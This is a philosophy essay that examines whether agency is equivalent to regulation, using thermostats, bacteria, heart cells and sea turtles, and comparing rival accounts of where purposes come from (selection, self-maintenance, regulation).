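One of his own examples shows that states with the same role can differ in what they represent. He imagines two devices built to the same specification, one mechanical and the other run by a computer, in separate arenas with lights and sounds in the same places. Each state of one device has the same role as the matching state of the other. But each device responds to the lights in its own arena, so an observer who knows about both arenas would say that the matching states represent different lights.

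The word "for" is more problematic. Cameron writes that the main difference between people and their artefacts lies in "function for", not "function of". On this view, a thermostat and an organism may do the same sort of thing, but the organism does it for itself. Nahas describes a long debate about the contrast between artefacts, which get their purposes from outside, and organisms, which appear to have their own.

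If Cameron is right about this difference, it affects his central claim, because the amended criterion requires an act to be intentional *for* the entity that does it. He says that the opening of his car's thermostat had a function for the car, and that the car had a function for him. He also says that the thermostat acted for its own goals. The table can't show that both statements are true, because it shows that the thermostat has a goal state but not whose goal it is, which depends on where goals come from.

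### What could support the match

The best evidence would be a fact about agents that regulation explains and that nobody used to define agency or regulation. The patients with cerebellar disease in the 1943 paper are a promising case, because their hands overshoot much as a badly adjusted feedback system does. None of Cameron's five definitions mentions overshooting, so it is informative that both people and machines do it. But this is evidence that people regulate their movements, which is the less controversial half of the equivalence.

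Ordinary judgements about action are another possible source. Someone walking down stairs can adjust to a loose step, whereas someone falling down them mostly can't. Regulation therefore plausibly explains a distinction that people drew long before anyone built a governor. Other judgements fit less well. The pupils regulate how much light reaches the retina, but hardly anyone would say that a person narrows their pupils the way they close a curtain. Cameron could say that the agent is the mechanism in the eye and not the person, but someone who doubts that thermostats are agents will doubt this too.

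Independent agreement from other philosophers would also give some support to mapping agency onto regulation. In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk (1981) defended a similar account, on which negative feedback explains what it is to have a purpose. Falk developed a theory of natural signs, replied to Richard Taylor's arguments, and held that evolution explains how feedback systems arise in nature, although evolution itself is neither purposive nor a feedback system. According to Cameron, Falk also thought that a negative feedback system was the simplest system whose states could represent anything for it.

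Cameron notes the similarity to Falk's account and says that mainly the terminology differs. The accounts also differ in substance, since Cameron thinks regulation need not involve feedback. A heater that senses only the weather outside could be an agent for Cameron, but it would have no purpose on Falk's account unless Falk stretched the word "feedback" to cover it. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Cameron had read Falk and both were responding to Taylor and drawing on Nagel.

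Cameron's best reply to all these doubts is that his theory explains simple and complex cases alike. If a single set of terms covers a bacterium, a thermostat and a driver, we don't need separate theories for organisms, machines and people, and we don't have to say at what point in evolution agency suddenly appeared. Cameron admits that he can't prove the theory. He thinks we can only test it by observing the world, experimenting with artefacts and asking how plausible it is.

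This is a real advantage, but its value depends on how much the shared terms explain. They explain the thermostat almost completely, since we need to know little more than that hot water lifts the valve and the open valve lets more water through. The driver who stops for petrol fits the same table, but the table puts both his trust in the gauge and his knowledge of what petrol is for under "cognitive process". It shows where an explanation of the driver would have to go, but the theory has yet to supply most of that explanation.

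## Which things would count as agents

Cameron's definitions cover much more than thermostats and bacteria. He counts every living cell as an agent, including heart muscle cells, which sense certain proteins and contract or relax in response. He also counts the feedback loop that controls hormones in human blood. When hormones from the glands build up, they inhibit the hypothalamus and the pituitary, which then stimulate the glands less. He says a knee jerk or a blink fits the same description. His more complex examples are guided missiles, people, insect colonies and some aspects of business corporations.

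He does not count the heart as a whole, the brain, measuring instruments or any computer that only calculates as agents. In his view, the heart has no perceptions and pumps for the body, not for itself. The brain has states that represent the world, but they represent it for the person whose brain it is. Measuring instruments, such as the fuel gauge, and such computers do nothing about what their states represent.

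### Acting for itself

The computer is fairly clearly not an agent, because it does not act. If an engineer connects it to wheels, as in Cameron's light-following device, it becomes part of an agent.

The heart and the brain are harder cases. Cameron excludes them mainly because they don't act for themselves, but the hormone loop doesn't seem to either. The body needs steady hormone levels just as it needs a steady supply of blood. Cameron says the loop's actions are for it "in terms of its capacity", which is to control hormone levels. By that reasoning, the heart's pumping is for the heart in terms of its capacity to pump.

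Cameron could rely instead on his claim that the heart has no perceptions. But when more blood flows into a heart, the muscle stretches, contracts harder and pumps more out. Even a heart removed from the body does this. The stretching fits Cameron's definition of a perception about as well as the warming of a valve does, and the heart's goal state would be pumping out as much blood as it receives.

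We could also take "for itself" to mean that an action helps the thing that does it keep existing. A bacterium passes this test when it swims towards food. An engine thermostat seems to fail, since it would last at least as long on a shelf. But the heart now passes, because some of the blood it pumps feeds its own muscle.

Neither meaning produces Cameron's list. The simplest repair would be to stop excluding the heart and the brain, and he comes close to this in a footnote that allows parts of the brain a "local agency". One person would then contain many agents, which he already accepts for cells.

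### The thermostat objection

Many readers will have objected, well before the hormone loop, that this account counts too many things as agents. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) uses the term "thermostat fallacy" for one version of this complaint, that if a thermostat has intentionality, the concept seems trivial. The paper is about intentionality, but the complaint applies equally to agency. Philosophers wanted to know how walking down stairs differs from falling down them, and an account that puts the walker in the same class as a valve no longer seems to address that question, even though it still uses the word "agency".

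The charge that Cameron's class of agents is trivial is easy to answer, because the class excludes fuel gauges, timers and rocks. Even with a broad class, we can still study what distinguishes particular kinds of agents. Zoologists count sponges as animals, although sponges have no nerves or muscles, and can still ask what is special about dogs.

It is useful to class sponges and dogs together as animals because they share an ancestry and much of their cell biology. A thermostat and a person walking downstairs have in common only that both regulate something. We can ask the person why they are going down, and blame them if they hurt someone on the way. Neither makes sense with a thermostat, so someone who cares about agency for these reasons learns little from hearing that thermostats have it too.

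A defender of the regulatory account can reply that thermostats are agents to a very low degree, or can add conditions that thermostats don't meet.

### Agency by degrees

Cameron replies that agency comes in degrees. His agents range from simple governors to people, and they differ in how varied their responses are and how far they combine different kinds of information. On this view, calling a valve an agent is like saying that ice contains thermal energy. That is true even though it sounds wrong, and the energy is the same kind that steam contains.

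The comparison works only if degrees of agency are degrees of one thing. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, also say that agency comes in degrees, but they measure something different. On their theory, a thing is goal-directed when a larger "field" surrounds and directs it, and it is an agent to the extent that the fields directing it are inside it.

Babcock and McShea contrast two swimmers who are both moving away from a beach. A rip current is carrying one of them, who can't control the direction. The other is swimming out to escape some noisy children. The second swimmer's wants, which Babcock and McShea suggest may be large-scale patterns of brain activity, direct the parts of the brain that control the muscles.

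On this account, one thing controls another when changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. In general, the more layers of control a thing has inside it, the more agency it has. A rock falling down a well has almost none. A hurricane has some, because its rotation directs its eye and the wall of cloud around it. A bacterium also has some, a dung beetle has more, and a human has far more than the beetle.

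This scale and Cameron's can give opposite results. A dung beetle leaves the dung pile in a fairly straight line by using polarised light from the sky. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with shields, the beetles could not find their way. Babcock and McShea say that such a beetle has *more* agency, because less outside it is directing it. They say the same of a bacterium with no food gradient to follow, although it will eventually starve. On Cameron's scale, the shielded beetle has less agency, because it has lost one of its ways of responding to the world.

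So it isn't enough to say that agency comes in degrees. Cameron's scale suits his theory better, since a shielded beetle is worse at regulating its path. But that shows only that the scale measures regulation, and his critics doubt that regulation is the same as agency.

### Individuals with norms of their own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, add three conditions. An agent must be an individual in its own right, be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by its own norms.

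The condition of individuality excludes things that count as a unit only because someone groups them. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" because a person finds it useful to group them. A living cell is a unit however anyone groups things, because it makes its own boundary. For individuality, Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation.

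They call the condition about the source of the interaction "interactional asymmetry", and they reject two simpler versions of it. An agent need not supply most of the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird uses the wind's energy. Statistics about which changes come first may also fail to identify the agent, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ only for a split second before gravity dominates both descents.

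Their solution is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment, *Q* the conditions governing their interaction, and *p* the conditions within *Q* that the agent can change. Slightly simplified, their equations are:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during some limited time

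The equations for *S* and *E* treat the agent and the environment alike. The equation for *p* does not, because the change in *p* depends on the state of the agent. A few muscle movements take the diver from standing on solid ground to falling through the air. The agent doesn't have to control what happens after that.

The norm condition rules out movements such as the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which originate in the person's own body but aren't actions, because the person isn't regulating them by any norm. The asymmetry condition is also needed. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's body gets what it needs, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium meets all three conditions if it swims towards food in a way that depends on its metabolism.

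An engine thermostat arguably satisfies the equations, since the position of its valve changes the flow of water. But its parts don't keep one another going, and an engineer chose the temperature it maintains. The conditions also seem to exclude the hormone loop and the knee jerk. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole acts on the agent as an external constraint.

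These conditions are non-mental, since they refer only to processes and what those processes depend on. They are also functional, because the processes could be chemical reactions, patterns in a brain or even social habits. We would have reasons to adopt them even if nobody had ever built a thermostat, because we would still need to explain tremors and falls. The claim that an agent's norms must come from its own self-maintenance is the most disputable part.

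### Causation by the whole organism

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask whether a whole organism can cause anything. Other causes might seem to do all the work, and their eight criteria are meant to show how an agent could still have some to do:

- **The surroundings might do all the causing.** An agent therefore needs a boundary that helps to keep it out of equilibrium with its surroundings (thermodynamic autonomy), and activity that begins inside it (endogenous activity).
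- **One part of the organism might do all the causing.** An agent must therefore be an organised pattern that lasts through time (persistence). Its parts must affect one another so much that no part decides the outcome alone (holistic integration), and events must be good or bad for the whole (agent-level normativity).
- **The smallest particles might do all the causing.** Physics at that level must therefore leave the outcome open (low-level indeterminacy), and different arrangements of particles must be able to have the same effect (multiple realisability). Past selection or learning must also explain why the system responds as it does (historicity).

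Even a bacterium looks less like a machine under the criterion of holistic integration, because its metabolic state affects the pathway from its receptors to its flagella. The same chemical can therefore have different effects at different times, and experimenters see a simple chain of causes only when they hold the metabolism constant. Potter and Mitchell cite brain scans as evidence of endogenous activity. Task-specific activity in these scans is typically only 1–2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas.

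Agent-level normativity also conflicts with Cameron's view that muscle cells have agency, though he agrees that their agency is subordinate. Potter and Mitchell argue that natural selection in animals favours whatever helps the whole body survive and reproduce. A muscle cell can't reproduce the animal, so its contractions are good or bad for the animal and not for the cell.

A thermostat meets some of these criteria, which are plainly not meant to exclude it. The particles in its valve have whatever indeterminacy other particles have, and many arrangements of the valve's molecules correspond to the same temperature. Potter and Mitchell treat the criteria as matters of degree, so a thermostat would score low on most of them rather than fail outright.

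None of the criteria is irreducibly mental. Potter and Mitchell say that agents act for reasons and that signals have meaning for them, but they explain both by history. A food chemical "means" something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped the bacterium's ancestors survive.

Low-level indeterminacy is a physical condition, not a functional one. If agency required it, it would be strange that a physicist could prove nobody had ever acted by showing that the world is deterministic. Babcock and McShea think control is what matters. Someone who throws dice may determine how they land without controlling the result, and adding randomness to the throw would not give them control.

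Historicity isn't functional in Cameron's sense either. An accidental double of a mammal would have no history of selection or learning to give its signals meaning, but Cameron's definition of function gives him no reason to deny that it acts.

### The ability to learn

*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* answers the thermostat objection directly, by giving six conditions for a system to have "regulatory intentionality":

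- its processes maintain its own organisation;
- error signals guide its activity;
- it keeps certain variables within limits, which define success and failure;
- it would respond suitably in a variety of circumstances;
- its way of regulating can change through learning or adaptation;
- it has enough internal variety for the disturbances it has to counter.

The paper denies that a thermostat meets the last three conditions, but this is doubtful for two of them. A thermostat would have responded suitably if the temperature had been different, and one that keeps an engine within the required range has enough variety for that job, even if not for others. An ordinary thermostat does fail the condition about learning or adaptation. It also seems to fail the condition about maintaining its own organisation, although the paper doesn't raise this objection.

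The paper is also inconsistent about thermostats. It presents the thermostat as the simplest case of regulatory intentionality, with an "extremely thin" aboutness, but later says that thermostats fall short of genuine intentionality. Both claims could hold if genuine intentionality starts with more complex systems, but the paper would then need to justify where it starts.

It imposes the six conditions "to avoid trivializing intentionality as mere reactivity". For the learning condition, this is close to saying that its purpose is to exclude thermostats. A better reason would be that when a system learns, the results of its own past behaviour help to explain what it does now, so its responses are less purely a designer's work. But this would not explain why an animal with only inborn responses should not qualify.

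The paper also applies its account to artificial intelligence. It argues that systems that learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to get more reward, have a stronger claim to minimal intentionality than language models that only generate text. It adds that agency appears once a model's outputs feed back into the control of an environment. Developers now often build such loops by giving a language model tools and returning the results to it. The paper's view matches Cameron's treatment of computers.

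The conditions fit learning systems less well than the paper suggests. If developers stop training a reinforcement learner and deploy it, the way it regulates may no longer change, even though it behaves exactly as it did at the end of training. A low reward also does not usually cause a program to break down, so it is unclear in what sense the program maintains its own organisation.

### The accounts compared

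The table applies each account to an engine thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards food, and a human being. Some verdicts are explicit in the works. The others, including most of those on the thermostat, follow from each account's conditions for agency.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Human being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Not an agent: it doesn't maintain itself, and its norm comes from an engineer | Agent: it meets all three conditions | Agent, but not when having a tremor |
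| Potter and Mitchell | Very low on most criteria: it has little activity of its own, and nothing is good or bad for it | Agent to some degree: it is active, integrated and shaped by selection | Agent to a high degree, with a brain that also learns |
| Babcock and McShea | Very little agency: the water outside it directs the valve | Some agency, and more when there is no food gradient | A great deal of agency, but little over where a rip current carries them |
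| *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* | Lowest grade, but not genuine intentionality | Probably meets all six conditions, if the adjustment of its receptors counts as adaptation | Meets all six conditions |

The accounts disagree mainly about whether a thermostat is an agent. All of them give the bacterium at least some standing as an agent, and none requires an agent to have language or consciousness. A philosopher can therefore deny that thermostats are agents without accepting irreducibly mental states, and Cameron's attempt to explain agency in non-mental terms could succeed even if he is wrong about thermostats.

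His claim that agency is equivalent to regulation could not. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right, some regulators are not agents.

The best independent reason for excluding thermostats is that nothing seems to be at stake for them. Barandiaran and colleagues arrive at the requirement that something be at stake for an agent by considering tremors. Potter and Mitchell, who cite them, reach a similar requirement by asking what makes a signal matter to a whole organism. Cameron can't easily dismiss this requirement, because his own criterion depends on the word "for", and he still has to show that keeping an engine cool is a goal of the valve and not just of the car's builders and drivers.

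## Where goals come from if no one designed them

A car's thermostat opens at 88 °C because an engineer chose that temperature. Richard Taylor, who thought purpose was irreducible, used facts like this to argue against calling feedback machines purposeful. He argued that any purpose such a machine has is really its designer's. If he was right, regulation can't explain where purposes come from, since every artificial regulator got its purpose from a person.

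### The 1950 exchange

Taylor attacked the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, which defined purposeful behaviour the same way for machines and organisms. *Philosophy of Science* printed his attack in its October 1950 issue, followed by a reply and a rejoinder.

Some of Taylor's points were about definitions. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that on the 1943 definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object behaves whenever things move around it, so a lamp-post on a busy street would count as behaving. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, listed several more of these complaints and remarked that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper.

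A more important complaint was about how we identify a machine's goal. Taylor doubted that we could do this for an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also makes a loud noise and ends up on the seabed. We say that its goal was to hit the ship, apparently because we know that navies want to sink ships.

In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls guided it instead of a driver. The man could discover what the car was following without knowing who or what was steering, because it would cross the road when he did and turn round if he doubled back. Likewise, a homing torpedo changes course when its target ship does, but not when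 the seabed gets deeper.

This shows how to identify a goal without asking the designer, but it doesn't show whose goal it is. For example, the police would arrest the driver of one car but look for the builder of the other.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor had not said what he thought purpose was. He admitted this in his rejoinder and gave an account in terms of belief and desire. He used both words broadly enough to say that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if the man had never thought about it. On this account, a machine without beliefs or desires has no purpose, however well it follows its target. So Taylor and his opponents disagreed both about what a purpose is and about who has the purposes that people attribute to machines.

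The psychologist William Powers made a related argument from history in a 1978 paper (IAPCT, 2022). He argued that engineers had to isolate the functions of perception, comparison and action before they could build them into an automatic system. He concluded that the resulting machine imitated a living organism, and that the engineers had been psychologists without realising it. But an imitation can have the feature that its maker copied, as an artificial heart does when it pumps blood. Powers's history would support Taylor only if a working copy could not have purpose.

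### A thermostat at the wrong setting

A device's current goal can differ from the one its designer intended. Suppose a designer wants a heater to keep a room at 20 °C, but someone at the factory sets it to 25 °C by mistake. If the heater has integral control, it warms the room by 20 degrees on a day when the room would otherwise be at 5 °C, and by 30 degrees on a day when it would otherwise be at −5 °C, so the room settles at 25 °C on both days.

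Suppose that, on the milder day, someone opens a window, which would cool the room by 5 degrees if the heater did not respond. The room falls to 20 °C, and the heater adds another 5 degrees. It corrects the departure from 25 °C even though 20 °C is the temperature the designer wanted.

The same thing happens in a toilet tank. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains that most tanks have a line marking the best water level, but that the valve closes when the float reaches a certain height. Moving the float along its link changes the level at which the water stops, wherever the line is.

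These cases show that a device's goal state can differ from its designer's aim, so Taylor's claim is false if "purpose" means the state the device regulates toward. But they don't show that the heater has a purpose of its own. Taylor could say that the designer's purpose was 20 °C, that the heater failed to achieve it, and that 25 °C was merely the result. After all, we call the heater mis-set only because we compare its goal state with what someone wanted.

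This is awkward for Cameron, because he gives two standards for an artefact's goals. He defines goals as the possible worlds that an agent's cognitive processes pick out, which makes the heater's goal 25 °C. But he also says that an artefact's agency is successful to the extent that it suits the goals "prescribed by its designer", and by that standard the heater fails every day. He could reconcile the two by distinguishing the goal a device has from the goal its makers intended, but then he would have to stop measuring the agent's success by the intended goal.

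The distinction is harder to draw when the sensor is faulty. Suppose the dial is correctly set to 20 °C but the sensor reads 5 degrees too low. The room again settles at 25 °C, and the heater responds to open windows as before. We could say that the heater's goal is 25 °C, or that its goal is 20 °C and it misrepresents the temperature. Both descriptions fit its effects on the room, so we need its design history to say that the sensor is at fault, as with the faulty pitch filter.

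Even when a goal comes from someone else, it need not remain that person's goal. A couple might have a child because they want an heir for the farm, and the child might grow up wanting to be a dentist. The parents' purpose explains why the child exists, but it isn't the child's purpose. A defender of Taylor can reply that the child has desires and the heater doesn't. That may be a good reason to deny that heaters have purposes, but it concerns what the heater is like now, not whether somebody designed it.

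### How evolution ends the series

Organisms are the more important case for Cameron because he thinks no one designed them. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) states the standard view in biology that natural selection, the differential reproduction of genes and combinations of genes, is a mechanistic process that explains why organisms have structures directed to ends. One such structure is the eye, which William Paley had taken as evidence of a designer. Ayala also thought biologists could not do without teleological explanations.

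Cameron uses natural selection to explain how organisms can have goals that no one gave them. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. The organisms that exist now are those whose ancestors survived and reproduced in environments that no agent had arranged for them.
2. The processes that produced their ancestors' behaviour were therefore at least "not inimical" to survival.
3. Resources were limited, so other things being equal, the processes that evolved were beneficial.
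4. Selection favoured behaviour that suited survival and reproduction in those environments.
5. A theorist can therefore interpret this behaviour as being for the organism's goals, such as getting food, avoiding danger or finding a mate.

None of these steps requires a designer or a future state that causes present behaviour. In Cameron's view, past events filtered out entities that acted in other ways, and the result looks planned.

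If the argument works, it also accounts for artefacts. An engineer chose the thermostat's opening temperature because they wanted the engine to last. The engineer's ability to want things came from evolution and upbringing, and evolution did not want anything. The chain of designers therefore ends in something that is not an agent, as Cameron needs it to. Taylor could then be right about the origin of every machine's purpose without undermining a general explanation of purpose.

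### From survival to goals

The weak points are in steps 3 and 5. Selection removes what is harmful enough, but what remains isn't necessarily beneficial. Suppose that a population always contains 100 bacteria, and that a mutation makes one of them turn slightly more often, with no effect on its chances of survival or reproduction. Eventually, every bacterium alive will descend from just one of the original 100. Each has the same chance of being that ancestor, so the mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading to the whole population. With enough such mutations, some will spread to every bacterium without benefiting any of them.

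Limited resources make this less likely for behaviour that uses a lot of energy, because wasting energy is harmful. Cameron probably has this in mind, and it is a reasonable presumption about swimming or hunting. He says in a footnote that spelling out "other things being equal" would involve contentious parts of evolutionary theory. Biologists then have to find out whether a particular habit was beneficial, and its survival alone is weak evidence that it was.

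Getting from a benefit to a goal takes a further step. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, point out that existing *because* of an effect is not the same as existing *in order to* produce it. They discuss the philosopher Justine Kingsbury's example of rocks on a beach. The sea wears away soft rocks faster than hard ones, so eventually most of the remaining rocks are hard. Their hardness explains why they are still there, but they aren't hard in order to survive.

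Cameron can say that the rocks have no goals because they don't regulate anything. This is a good answer, but it changes what evolution contributes to the argument. If regulation gives an organism its goal, then natural selection explains only how organisms that regulate came to exist. It doesn't make the states they regulate toward into goals.

The difference matters when the environment changes. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl at night towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on an unlit beach is over the sea. On a beach with streetlights, many crawl inland and die. If someone turns a hatchling aside, it turns back towards the lights, so it is using light to regulate its direction. But evolution preserved this behaviour because it led earlier hatchlings to water. Whether the hatchling is succeeding or failing depends on whether we take its goal to be the light or the sea.

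Cameron's definition of goals suggests that the goal is the light. But he also says that an organism's cognitive processes pick out survival and reproduction when they work "Normally", a word he takes from Millikan and uses to mean the way they worked in the past when they helped ancestors reproduce. This suggests that the goal is the sea. He needs both ideas because he uses regulation to identify what an organism is doing and history to identify when it has gone wrong.

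### Selected effects

Millikan, Karen Neander and others hold that a trait gets its purpose from its history. They develop an idea from the philosopher Larry Wright, who argued in the 1970s that a purposive trait is there because of what it tends to do. On their accounts, a trait's purpose is its selected effect, the effect that explains why selection preserved it. The purpose of the hatchling's crawling, on this view, is to reach the sea.

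This view is attractive mainly because it explains how an animal can fail to reach a goal. A hatchling that dies on the road was still supposed to reach the water, because that is where crawling took its ancestors.

The main difficulty is that selection can occur where there seems to be no purpose. Besides the rocks, González de Prado and Saborido cite Bedau's example of clay crystals that grow from seeds and reproduce at different rates. The crystals appear to meet the conditions for natural selection, but hardly anyone would say that a crystal's shape was *for* anything. The philosopher Justin Garson replies that selection creates purposes only in populations whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. This excludes the rocks, since each wears away at its own rate whatever happens to the others. But it isn't obvious why competition should turn an effect into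 a purpose.

Selected effects also don't always match what biologists study. A physiologist can find out what the kidneys do for an animal by examining it, without knowing anything about its ancestors. Defenders of the historical view may be right that she has discovered what the kidneys do and not why they are there, but she would probably think she had discovered what they are for.

### Self-maintenance

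Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno, Leonardo Bich and others look for purposes in the way a living organism keeps itself going. An organism has to obtain nutrients, repair its parts and get rid of waste, or it will soon die. The heart pumps blood to organs such as the lungs and gut, which supply what the heart needs to keep pumping. On this kind of account, a trait's purpose is what it contributes to maintaining the organism, which in turn maintains the trait.

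This account keeps Wright's idea that a trait is there because of its effects, but places the loop within a single life. As González de Prado and Saborido point out, such an account can still be historical in a sense without depending on evolutionary history, since the heart's earlier beats help explain why the heart still exists.

Cameron uses a related idea, Maturana and Varela's concept of autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts and boundary. He treats autopoiesis as necessary for life and agency as what supports it. In a bacterium, for example, autopoiesis explains the need for food, and regulation explains how the bacterium gets it.

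Combining the two gives Cameron a better answer to Taylor than regulation alone does. Unlike a heater, a bacterium has something at stake in its own regulation, regardless of what its ancestors did. But this supports saying that organisms have goals of their own and thermostats don't, which is not the conclusion Cameron wants.

The main difficulty with self-maintenance is that organisms also do things that don't maintain them. Pacific salmon swim upriver, breed and die. Swimming upriver doesn't help the salmon survive, but it would be strange to deny that it has a purpose. A defender can say that the self-maintaining system is the line of salmon, not the individual fish. The account then has to explain what makes a series of separate fish one system, and it looks much more like an account based on evolutionary history.

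González de Prado and Saborido raise another problem, about perpetuation. A candle flame helps to maintain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but its heat doesn't seem to have a purpose. Most defenders require something more complex, with parts that do different jobs and depend on one another. This requirement excludes the flame, but like Garson's condition about competition, it needs a justification besides giving the right answer.

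### Regulation as selection

González de Prado and Saborido propose regulation as a third source of purposes. They accept for the sake of argument that selection creates purposes, and argue that regulation, like natural selection, is a kind of selection in biology.

On this account, selection is differential reinforcement, in which some items persist or become more common, and others don't, because of their features or effects. A gardener who cuts the weeds and leaves the flowers is selecting flowers. Selection doesn't require reproduction, since employers select staff from a pool of applicants. It also doesn't require a population of competitors, because an examiner can pass or fail a single candidate for a prize.

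A regulator seems to do something similar with an organism's behaviour. The proteins that control a bacterium's flagella let it keep swimming when it is heading towards food and tend to interrupt it when it is heading away. González de Prado and Saborido conclude that the purpose of the movement is to reach higher concentrations of food. In general, a trait has the purpose of producing an effect if a regulatory mechanism has reinforced the trait because it tends to produce that effect.

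On this account, regulation requires a specialised subsystem that modulates other parts of the organism, is sensitive to the relevant changes, and works to some extent independently, at its own rate. The rest of the organism must also maintain this subsystem. A marble in a bowl and a beach both resist disturbance, but they aren't regulators because they have no such subsystem.

The resulting purposes are modest. González de Prado and Saborido claim only that behaviour meeting a regulator's standard is good by that standard, in the way that a successful murder is good as a murder. They aren't saying it is a good thing that the bacterium finds food, which helps answer the complaint that a causal process can't create values.

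Their account fits swimming bacteria better than it fits another of their examples, the control of blood sugar. The bacterium's run continues because of its effect. It takes the bacterium towards more food, and the rising concentration prevents a tumble. When blood sugar is high, the pancreas releases insulin, which prompts muscle cells to take up glucose. This lowers blood sugar, so the pancreas releases less insulin and the uptake slows down. If the uptake did not lower blood sugar, the pancreas would release more insulin, as it often does in people whose cells respond weakly to it. The pancreas therefore stimulates the uptake most strongly when the uptake is failing to lower blood sugar, which is its supposed purpose.

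González de Prado and Saborido could reply that the pancreas reinforces a process that generally tends to lower blood sugar, even if it doesn't on a particular occasion. But the pancreas responds to sugar, not to general tendencies. The obvious explanation is that natural selection favoured animals whose pancreas stimulated a process with the right tendency. If so, the purpose seems to come from natural selection after all. The same problem arises for any regulator that works by reducing an error, because success removes the signal that produced the response.

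González de Prado and Saborido discuss another objection, that a regulator sets a standard for what it regulates but not for itself. If an organism had only one regulator, regulation alone would not give that regulator a purpose or make it capable of malfunctioning. They answer that complex organisms have many regulators, some of which regulate others. This gives most regulators a purpose, but those at the top of the hierarchy still have none unless something below regulates them in turn or natural selection supplies one.

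This matters for Cameron, because he attributes goals to regulators such as the thermostat. González de Prado and Saborido don't extend their account to cars, since a car does nothing to maintain its thermostat. If we did extend it, the flow of water would have a purpose, but the thermostat that controls the flow would not. So even philosophers who trace purposes to regulation don't necessarily attribute them to the things Cameron calls agents.

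### An organism with no ancestors

The accounts usually agree about ordinary organisms, because natural selection tends to favour regulators that help organisms survive. To see where the accounts differ, suppose that a chance collision of molecules produces an exact double of *E. coli*. It has no ancestors, but it swims towards food as an ordinary *E. coli* does.

A second double can separate self-maintenance from regulation. González de Prado and Saborido imagine bacteria whose receptors respond to a substance that was absent where the bacteria evolved and that does them no good. Suppose the second double is attracted to such a substance.

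| Account | Double attracted to food | Double attracted to a useless substance |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Its swimming has no purpose, because no selection has preserved it | Its swimming has no purpose |
| Self-maintenance | The purpose is to reach food, at least once the cell has begun to renew its parts | Its approach has no purpose, because it contributes nothing to the cell |
| Regulation as selection | The purpose is to reach food, once the regulator has prolonged a run | The purpose is to reach the substance |
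| Cameron's definition of goals | The goal is to reach food | The goal is to reach the substance |

Most people would probably say that the first double is looking for food as much as any bacterium is, which counts against the selected-effects account. Its defenders can reply that our judgements about impossible coincidences are unreliable, because we are used to bacteria with ancestors and may be assuming that the double has them too.

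However, something like this must have happened at least once. If accidents of chemistry produced the first living things, as Cameron believes, at some point there were cells with no history of selection. They would have been far simpler than *E. coli*, and may not have regulated very much. But on a selected-effects account, they had no purposes, no matter how much they regulated. Purposes appeared only after selection had worked on their descendants, and there need not have been a first cell that had them.

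Every account in the table ends the regress, because none of them starts with an agent. They differ about when goals began and what made them goals. Under Cameron's definition, the first double has a goal immediately, but evolution can't explain that goal, because the double never evolved. His explanation of natural goals is therefore about how they arose on Earth, and his theory of what a goal *is* has to rest on regulation.

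The second double is a problem for Cameron's definition, which implies that the double is pursuing its goal successfully even if it swims towards the useless substance until it starves. Cameron could say that the substance isn't good *for* the double, but he would then need a standard other than the state to which the double regulates. Self-maintenance is the most obvious candidate.

### Is agency needed to explain any of this?

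James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who write on the theory and philosophy of biology, doubt that biologists gain anything by calling organisms agents. They criticize a group of researchers who treat agency as something that neither an organism's mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that complex feedback mechanisms, which evolved by natural selection, explain the same behaviour better, and that talk of agency has not led to new experimental research.

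Bacterial swimming illustrates their point. Biochemists can describe the pathway from a bacterium's receptors to its flagella, and evolutionary biologists can explain why bacteria have it. If someone adds that the bacterium is an agent with the goal of finding food, it isn't clear what more we can explain or predict.

One reply uses Potter and Mitchell's point that the pathway doesn't act alone, because the cell's metabolism affects it. But metabolism is also a mechanism, so DiFrisco and Gawne can accept the point as a good argument against studying one pathway in isolation.

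Another reply is that goals help us predict behaviour in new circumstances. González de Prado and Saborido claim this advantage for purposes that come from regulation. We would expect a bacterium to swim towards a useless substance if we knew what it regulated towards, but not if we knew only what had benefited its ancestors. This shows that we need to know more than evolutionary history, but not that we need to know more than the mechanism, since a biochemist who knew which substances bound to the receptors would make the same prediction.

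A more promising reply is that "agency" names a pattern that different mechanisms share. A bacterium and a dog find food in such different ways that describing one mechanism tells us almost nothing about the other, but both will usually get around an obstacle they have never met. The definition in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) fits this reply. Critics can answer that "regulation" already names the pattern, so anyone defending the extra word has to say what agents have in common that other regulators lack.

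One possible difference between agents and other regulators is that agents have purposes of their own. Nahas contrasts these with purposes that someone has given a thing, and a description of feedback alone does not distinguish the two. Mechanism and selection might still explain what makes a purpose a thing's own, just as we can explain what makes a cell alive without giving up the word "alive".

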